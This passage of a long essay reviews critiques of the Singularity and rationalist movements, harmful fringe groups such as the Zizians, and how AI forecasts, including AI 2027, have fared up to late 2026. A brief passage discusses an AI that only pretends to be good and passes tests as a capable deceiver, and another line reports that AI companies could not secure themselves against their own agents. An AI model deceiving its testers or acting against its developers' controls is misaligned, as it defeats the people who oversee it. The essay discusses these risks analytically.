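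Critics still often mix the two kinds of argument, as Cegłowski did. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz wrote that he had once read Yudkowsky and believed in a sudden takeoff. Then he started making hardware, where suppliers send the wrong part and chips warp in the oven. He added that a chip takes three months to make, with little human involvement. If so, even a superhuman designer could test only four successive generations of chips a year. This is a real argument about speed, and the word "cult" in the title adds nothing to it. However, the manufacturing time does not limit improvements in software that runs on existing chips.

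### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, extended the criticism from a religion to a family of ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* the next year. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to live longer and gain new abilities.
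- Extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and creating or becoming new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism, here meaning the rationalist community's effort to reason better.
- Effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible by using evidence and reason.
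- Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres investigated why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read leading figures' writings, used investigative reporting on funding and projects, and drew on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They concluded that the seven ideologies share a history, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes and great influence among technology billionaires. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, argues on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement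 to build AGI, and that the language of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

The evidence for a shared history is good. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The social overlap is also easy to document. Bostrom was a transhumanist before he became a leading longtermist, and he influenced Yudkowsky, whose institute later received millions of dollars from a funder close to effective altruism. But an idea need not keep the faults of its origins. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation, and their use in a medical trial does not discredit the trial.

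The charge about present attitudes needs current evidence. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres quote objectionable statements by prominent people and point to the community's preoccupation with IQ. Some of the evidence is damning for individuals. Bostrom, for example, apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. But quotations from leaders can't show how common such views are among the thousands of people who use one of the seven labels. Finding that out would take something like a survey.

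The best-known objection comes from Ozy Brennan, a writer and member of the rationalist community. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* argues that it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as holding all of them. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop AI development, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Brennan accepted that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, much as Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant. Torres has since said that an effective altruist who cares only about poverty or animals is not a TESCREAList, which removes part of the objection.

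Torres also answers that the optimists and the pessimists have almost the same vision of the far future. That may be true, but it makes the label more useful to a historian than to a voter, who cannot tell from the label alone whether a TESCREAList wants to speed up AI or ban it.

The two sides also disagree about what such beliefs lead people to do. Torres asked what someone who thinks paradise is at stake would consider forbidden. Brennan replied that effective altruists rarely act on their wilder thought experiments, and that they had universally condemned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor who committed an enormous fraud. That condemnation does not show that effective altruist ideas played no part in the fraud, though greed and overconfidence are enough to explain many frauds.

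Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is meant to do everything, because nobody can list the tasks it should and should not perform. They would rather see developers build tools with a defined purpose. This argument doesn't depend on the paper's genealogy, so a reader can accept it without holding any opinion about Galton. Karnofsky had also preferred limited tools in 2012, for quite different reasons.

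By 2025 Horgan had moved in the same direction as Torres. "I used to think the Singularity cult was funny, but now it scares me," Horgan (2025) wrote in *The Singularity Cult*. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now held some version of the belief and had grown close to President Trump. He stood by his 2008 description of the Singularity as a pseudoscientific fantasy, saying there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since. He overstated the case on cancer, because drugs that turn the immune system against tumours have extended many lives. More strikingly, the progress that surprised him came in AI, which he had made fun of in 2008. He had called the believers a cult throughout, but this had not helped him judge which of their predictions would prove more accurate.

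### Harmful groups at the edge of the rationalist community

So far "cult" has been a figure of speech, but a few groups have deserved the word in something closer to its ordinary sense, in which leaders or group pressure take over members' lives and harm them. Even this sense is imprecise. On his podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guessed that people associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. The rationalist community has at least one of these traits, since its members strongly hold beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society.

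In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research, wrote publicly about psychological harm at the organisation, a small group that had studied psychology and whose members mixed socially with the rationalists. Days later Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, described secrecy about research there and a fear of AI that had put people under severe strain. LessWrong users argued at length about how far MIRI was responsible and how far the social circle around it was. Both accounts are personal testimony, but Taylor's matters more for judging the movement because MIRI is one of its central organisations.

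The Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after their leader's online name, Ziz, made national news in 2025. Reporters have connected the group with six violent deaths. In 2022 a landlord in California survived a stabbing, during which he shot one of the alleged attackers dead. At the end of that year, someone killed the parents of another member in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 someone killed the landlord, who was by then a witness against several members. A few days later, a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont. Prosecutors charged several people.

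The Zizians were not part of the main rationalist organisations and were hostile to them. In 2019 police arrested the group's leader and three others at a protest against an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. The commentator Ian Leslie wrote that most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in *Asterisk* in August 2025, counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of the groups seem to have done no harm. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with them to find out why a community devoted to clear thinking had produced such groups. Brennan was open about being an insider whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. That closeness could have softened the criticism, but it also helped Brennan interview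 people who would probably have refused a stranger.

Scholars of such groups often treat the beliefs as a cover for control by a leader, but most of the people who spoke to Brennan insisted that the beliefs had done the damage. The Zizians held an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally), under which they should always escalate when threatened. The rule is attractive because nobody will threaten a person who is certain to fight back. But if a person loses 10 by giving in and 1,000 by fighting, the rule leaves them better off only if it prevents more than 99% of threats, and a landlord or a police officer who has never heard of it will not be deterred. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to blame a leader's daily control for what he allegedly did.

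Researchers at Leverage began with a theory meant to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They questioned one another in sessions that could last six hours or more. When the theory proved incomplete, they explored the idea that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. Over time, many came to treat the occult as a real force, and even deciding who would collect the groceries meant working around somebody's belief in magic. Brennan's interviewees said that Leverage had no single villain. A trainer who broke someone down in a session might have panic attacks herself that night.

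A third group, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival, and it did have a dominant leader. He taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. If a follower objected, the leader would consult several others and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. If he consulted eight followers who each had a one-in-four chance of agreeing, he would find at least one supporter 90% of the time, so hearing that a friend saw nothing wrong gave the objector almost no evidence that the objection was mistaken.

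Isolation made all this worse. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated within the group, and the organisation provided food, transport and help in a crisis. Its teams kept their work secret even from one another, so the healthier ones could not check the others. Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better. Brennan found that other groups also tended to stay sane if they wrote programs or built things for the outside world, unlike groups that talked for ten hours about their own feelings. CFAR, which might have developed the same problems, mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help.

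The main organisations still bear some responsibility. Brennan thinks that Yudkowsky's Sequences implicitly promise readers they can become brilliant and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. This attracts people with serious problems who want an authority to fix them and give them a part in its plan. The belief that AI may soon kill everyone adds to the pressure, because most people can't get a job preventing it and may blame their own depression or lack of discipline. One man who had joined an early rationalist house told Brennan that he used to get out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on it. His housemates helped him learn to program and drive, and he recovered, but others with the same beliefs ended up in worse groups.

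Nobody knows whether rationalists form harmful groups more often than other people do. One interviewee suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical motive gets more attention than an ordinary one. Half a dozen harmful rationalist groups are enough to justify a warning to newcomers, but to find out whether the rate is unusually high, someone would have to count the abusive groups among, say, yoga studios or start-ups in the same city and divide by the number of people involved.

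### Yudkowsky's reply and the problem of disproof

Long before these groups appeared, Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, that any group with a goal will slide towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it, because people naturally favour their own side. He compared such a group to a house in summer, which warms up unless someone runs the air conditioner. Calling the cause "rationality", he wrote, protects it no better than a sign saying "Cold!" would cool the house. He therefore thought people should ask how far a group has slid and what it is doing about it, rather than whether it is a cult.

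This is a better reply than a flat denial, and it gives outsiders something to check. Yudkowsky has followed some of his own advice. According to Brennan, he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation and has stayed out of efforts to organise the community. But keeping his distance also means he is not there to help with the constant effort needed to stop a group from becoming a cult. Brennan's suggestions are more practical. Brennan recommends that members keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and have several friends outside the community. Brennan also recommends that the community be honest with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety, and talk more about things, such as murder, that nobody should do even for an apparently excellent reason.

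His other reply, to Horgan, was that one cannot settle facts about machines by examining the psychology of believers. He was right, as the smallpox campaign shows. The religious comparison is more useful as a warning about how people come to hold a belief and what might make them give it up. Brennan's interviewees described groups that dismissed critics as ignorant or evil, and such groups can no longer learn from their critics. Karnofsky saw a milder form of this in the Singularity Institute, but its supporters welcomed his critique on their own forum, which a cult would be unlikely to do.

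A belief can also resist disproof because of its content, even when the believers are open-minded. One example is the institute's warning about an AI that only pretends to be good. Suppose a dangerous AI would pass a long series of tests 90% of the time and a safe one would always pass. Someone who began by thinking danger and safety were equally likely should still put the chance of danger at about 47% after the AI passes, so good behaviour can do little to change that person's mind. Religious believers have often explained away a missing sign in a similar way, but the reasoning is reasonable here because a capable deceiver would also pass most tests. Anyone who holds the belief for good reasons should be able to name other evidence that would change their mind, such as results from a reliable method of reading an AI's goals from inside its network.

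## AI forecasts by insiders and sceptics, scored up to 2026

Critics of the Singularity movement often accused it of expecting too much from AI too soon. That charge is now easier to test because researchers have collected dated forecasts, many with probabilities, from people inside and outside the field. Most of these forecasters expected too little of AI in 2025 and 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

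In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which top school pupils write proofs for six hard problems. AI reached gold-level performance by 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

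In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded its proofs. A Google DeepMind model got the same score, with official certification.

The superforecasters gave the event a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score on this question is 0.977 squared, or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts scored 0.84. A forecaster who had said 25% would have scored 0.56. Because 25% is about 11 times 2.3%, someone who had trusted that forecaster and the superforecasters equally should now favour that forecaster by about 11 to 1.

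One event still proves little. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen, and a critic can always pick that one out afterwards. The rival forecaster might also give 25% to every event. Each time such an event fails to happen, the odds shift back towards the superforecasters by 1.3 to 1, so nine failures would cancel out the 11 to 1 advantage that the rival gained from the one that happened.

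The institute had three more AI results, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had put the probability of AI reaching the scores it did at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, while experts had put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Four underestimates of AI progress are better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together.

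Across the 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, and there their forecasts were more accurate.

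### The surprise in mathematics

People who work on AI also badly underestimated its progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved problem like one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

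On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts the effort at as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) thought this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

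A median date does not show what chance the researchers gave to a solution by the end of 2026. If a researcher thought the chance was the same each year until a solution came, and even by 2054, that implies a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a Brier score of about 0.91. Another group of experts did better on an easier question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

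Earlier surveys had already given reasons for caution about such dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer was an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. Respondents did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2116, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. These discrepancies suggest that building AI does not make people good at predicting when it will reach such milestones.

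People close to the movement also erred on the slow side. Bio Anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra made for Open Philanthropy in 2020, estimated when AI would match people by comparing the computing power used to train it with quantities from biology. A 2023 version that allowed for AI improving itself moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 "now feels on the late side", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

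AI has yet to solve many open problems in mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the best models can solve about 90% of well-defined research problems without help. But on a list of 49 open problems, AI had solved ten (about 20%) by autumn 2026, five alone and five with human partners. Some of the problems may be much harder than others.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published an article in March 2025 arguing that AI might well match people at most mental work by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. He joined the expert panel mentioned above that August, and in October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened.

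| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
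| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that something company leaders promise in six months will arrive in six to eighteen months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

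Todd gave two main reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd had guessed that the future rate would be about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low test scores. If each doubling of a score takes about the same amount of progress, going from 10% to 20% is about as hard as going from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to gain another two points will therefore guess too low.

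Todd chose and graded the comparisons alone, and the timing made it easier to identify forecasts that were too low than those that were too high. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by September, but nobody can be sure it was too high until December. For example, Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in combined revenue looked too optimistic in October, but there were still two months left. This bias could exaggerate the pattern, but it could not explain the gap between 32% and 94% on FrontierMath.

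### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year history of 2022 to 2026 that was as realistic as he could make it. A scenario, unlike a list of predictions, has to explain how one development leads to the next, and it gives graders plenty to check.

The writer Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

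*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is more systematic. It splits the forecast for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and marks 19 as right, 9 as partly right and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions right for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. The grader marked as wrong the prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024, but one reader thought it was "completely on the money".

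The result is better than the 42% that volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, but Kurzweil was looking ten years ahead and Kokotajlo at most three. It is still impressive for 2021. The grader thought Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on effects on society, and had underestimated AI's abilities.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over first its programming and then its research, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2027. The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They used trends, wargames and experts' comments, and later added a more hopeful ending in which people slow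 AI development.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the team's single most likely year, but many readers took it as the date the team expected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2025 and 2026 together, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event by the end of that year is only 30%, and it does not pass 50% until 2029. Lifland explained in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but the median had moved later by the time they published. The team added a note about this to its website in November 2025.

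In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the date. The model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming its best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. One method began with measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, and an AI has an 80% "time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour.

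As titotal explains in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the authors gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that starts at 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which raise the horizon to 256 hours, take 29 months. The next ten take only about ten months. Even an infinite number of doublings takes a finite time:

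4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity within four years, even if it starts at a billionth of a second. Such a curve can still be useful over a short period, but titotal saw little reason to choose this one.

The model had other problems. Run backwards, it implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated AI's effect at 3% to 30%. The forecasters described fitting a curve to a test of research skills, but their program did not use the result. They had also shared a graph that did not come from the model. METR's data had only eleven points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them. The superhuman coder would arrive within about a year on the fastest curve and never on the slowest.

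*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a long reply published in December 2025, concedes several mistakes. The AI 2027 group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. After the group corrected the model and added a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. But the group denied that the model was bad. It thought that even a flawed model was a better guide than intuition alone for decisions people have to make that depend on when AI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school.

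They also defended the disputed curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which it can reach through a finite amount of progress only if the doublings keep getting easier. This is a reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it does not support the 10% figure or show that the acceleration had begun.

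The 27-month correction shows that the original date was much less certain than it looked. Later measurements have not settled which curve is right. The best model in METR's data in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 15 minutes, and by Todd's account the best models reached three hours in April 2026. The disputed curve predicts almost exactly this twelvefold rise in fourteen months, but so does a plain exponential that doubles every four months. After 45 months, the horizon would be infinite on the disputed curve and about 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, on the exponential.

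### How closely events have followed the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also scores the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, by how fast the world is moving compared with it. If the scenario expected something after twelve months and it took sixteen, the pace is 75%. The paper puts the overall pace at about 65%. AI had improved much less than predicted on a test of fixing faults in real software, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, had a lead of three to nine months.

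Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

AI 2027's wrong predictions were mostly about governments, institutions and the public. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority, as it does in the story. AI companies had not become as secure as the story's OpenBrain, since Anthropic and OpenAI could not even protect themselves against their own agents. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, although its authors suspected that they had chosen a poor survey question to measure this.

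An outside project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, found in April 2026 that 27 of 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, thirteen were showing early signs of coming true, and nine were not yet testable. One prediction came true about a year early, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software.

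The forecasters deserve some credit for reporting that progress was slower than they had predicted, whereas Kurzweil gave himself a score of 86%. But their estimate of the pace is still imprecise. The February figure rises from about 65% to 75% if each prediction counts equally, because seven of the fifteen are about computing power. The most important quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research, and nobody can observe it directly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters called their figure for it "an educated guess".

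Their expected dates became later during 2025, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported Kokotajlo's admission that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The dates became earlier again in 2026, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and later updates record. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

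| Kokotajlo's forecast made in | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that matches people at most mental work | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |

Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and these forecasters explain each change in public. The size of the changes also suggests that nobody knows the timing well. In August 2026 Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, an uncertainty that the central date alone doesn't show.

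### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later the group announced a much larger change. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a score that combines many tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was by then responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

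If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

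Even in the group's fastest model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. The model's probability may have been too low, or METR's estimate may have been too high. If someone starts at 4% and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not, the report should raise their estimate to 25%. The group evidently trusted METR much more than its own model. That is reasonable given the model's history, but the group's new date depends heavily on a study of one company. The 80% is a guess, and METR removed from the public report its evidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, which is an important step in the argument.

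The forecast was published quickly, with a warning that its calculations might contain errors. It is still much easier to check than most predictions of a Singularity, because anyone can see by the end of 2027 whether AI companies still need human researchers.

### What sceptics still get right

Williams argues for what he calls "responsible" scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and rejects the idea that it is only a fancy form of autocomplete. He doubts that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world within a few years. Each of these claims predicts the direction, speed and scale of a change. Williams thinks the best objections count only against the predicted speed and scale, and that none is conclusive.

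His first reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest change in history needs very strong evidence. This principle is sensible, but it doesn't establish how low a probability to assign. A similar instinct may have led superforecasters to give a gold medal a 2.3% chance. Their failure should make sceptics less confident in their caution. Williams roughly agrees, saying that the believers might be right and that governments should take the possibility seriously.

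The economic evidence so far supports the sceptics. Todd found no large effects from AI on total output or employment by October 2026, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. Revenue of $100 billion a year is extraordinary for two young companies, but it equals only about a third of 1% of American output. AI's contribution to output could be larger than that revenue if customers gain more than they pay, but a general economic transformation should eventually show up in the growth figures.

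Company leaders' errors were small by the standards of this subject, but they matter to anyone making plans. A business that cancels hiring because a chief executive promises capable AI in six months may have to wait a year and a half for it. Leaders also have products to sell. Their accuracy may come partly from seeing unreleased models, which would help them much more with the next year than with the next decade. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, and those forecasts run to about 2030.

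Sceptics who make dated claims can be scored too. One prediction in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a LessWrong member, was that language models would be "broadly acknowledged to be plateauing" by the end of that year. It has a year left to come true, but the results of 2026 make it look unlikely. A defender of *AI 2027* pointed out that its authors also expected the main events to come after 2027, so the two sides were closer than the title *AI 2027* suggested.

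### Why this does not settle the question of extinction

The tournament was designed partly to find out whether accurate forecasters agree about long-term risks, and they do not. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The people who did best on short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

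A forecast of extinction from AI multiplies the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose two people both thought in 2022 that such an AI had a 50% chance of arriving this century, and both raise this to 90% after the results in mathematics. If one thinks the AI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, their estimate of extinction rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. If the other thinks it would have a 50% chance, theirs rises from 25% to 45%. The two estimates still differ by a factor of ten. To settle that disagreement, they would need evidence about AI's goals and people's ability to control it, which a mathematics test does not provide.

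Claims about a sudden transformation have a similar gap. Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* was harder to write than his 2021 scenario because it follows fairly ordinary progress for about two years and then predicts an intelligence explosion. Every success that graders have credited to him comes from the ordinary part, and someone who is very good at extending a trend can still be wrong about when it will break. The proofs of 2026 remove one popular reason for dismissing an explosion, the belief that AI would stall long before it could do original research. But they don't show whether faster research would quickly change factories, hospitals and governments, where people cannot check each step by computer.

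More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

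## What makes people trust a forecaster

Most people will never read the results of a forecasting tournament or work out a Brier score. They decide whether to believe a forecaster from cues they can see, such as the forecaster's fame, confident tone and employer. Psychologists have tested several of these cues, and some are poor guides to accuracy.

### Fame and boldness

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed completely about where it was heading, and he started collecting predictions he could check. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists were barely more accurate than "dart-throwing chimps".

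Tetlock also found that the experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs make better television guests because they tell a clear story. Producers may therefore prefer experts who are already overconfident, and fame may not make anyone's judgment worse.

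In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the economic forecasts that the *Wall Street Journal* collects. They found that the forecasters who had correctly called the most extreme outcomes had worse records overall. Someone who predicts a crash every year will be among the few to call the next one, and may become famous for it.

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both look like hedgehogs, so these results are a reason to be cautious about their forecasts. But Tetlock's experts mostly predicted politics and economics, where a bold theory usually implies more change than happens. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that expecting slow change is a good habit for short-term questions but may be a bad one for long-term questions. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the habit can also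 fail within a few years.

### Confidence before and after a mistake

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. One witness was confident about everything, while another was confident about the main testimony but unsure about a minor detail. At first people found the fully confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had got the detail wrong, they trusted the unsure witness more.

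A forecaster who admits doubt therefore loses less after a mistake, provided that the audience finds out about it. Someone who predicts a Singularity for 2045 can benefit from sounding certain for decades before anyone can check the prediction. In a 2019 study, Tenney and other colleagues found that people who had shown overconfidence through tone and posture lost less of their reputation than people who had put it into words, because tone and posture made no definite claim to hold against them. Vague predictions may protect a forecaster in the same way, which would help explain why Kurzweil's loopholes annoyed his critics so much.

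An adviser can apparently express uncertainty without losing credibility by confidently stating a probability, such as "There is a 70% chance that the home team will win." *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events such as sports games. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

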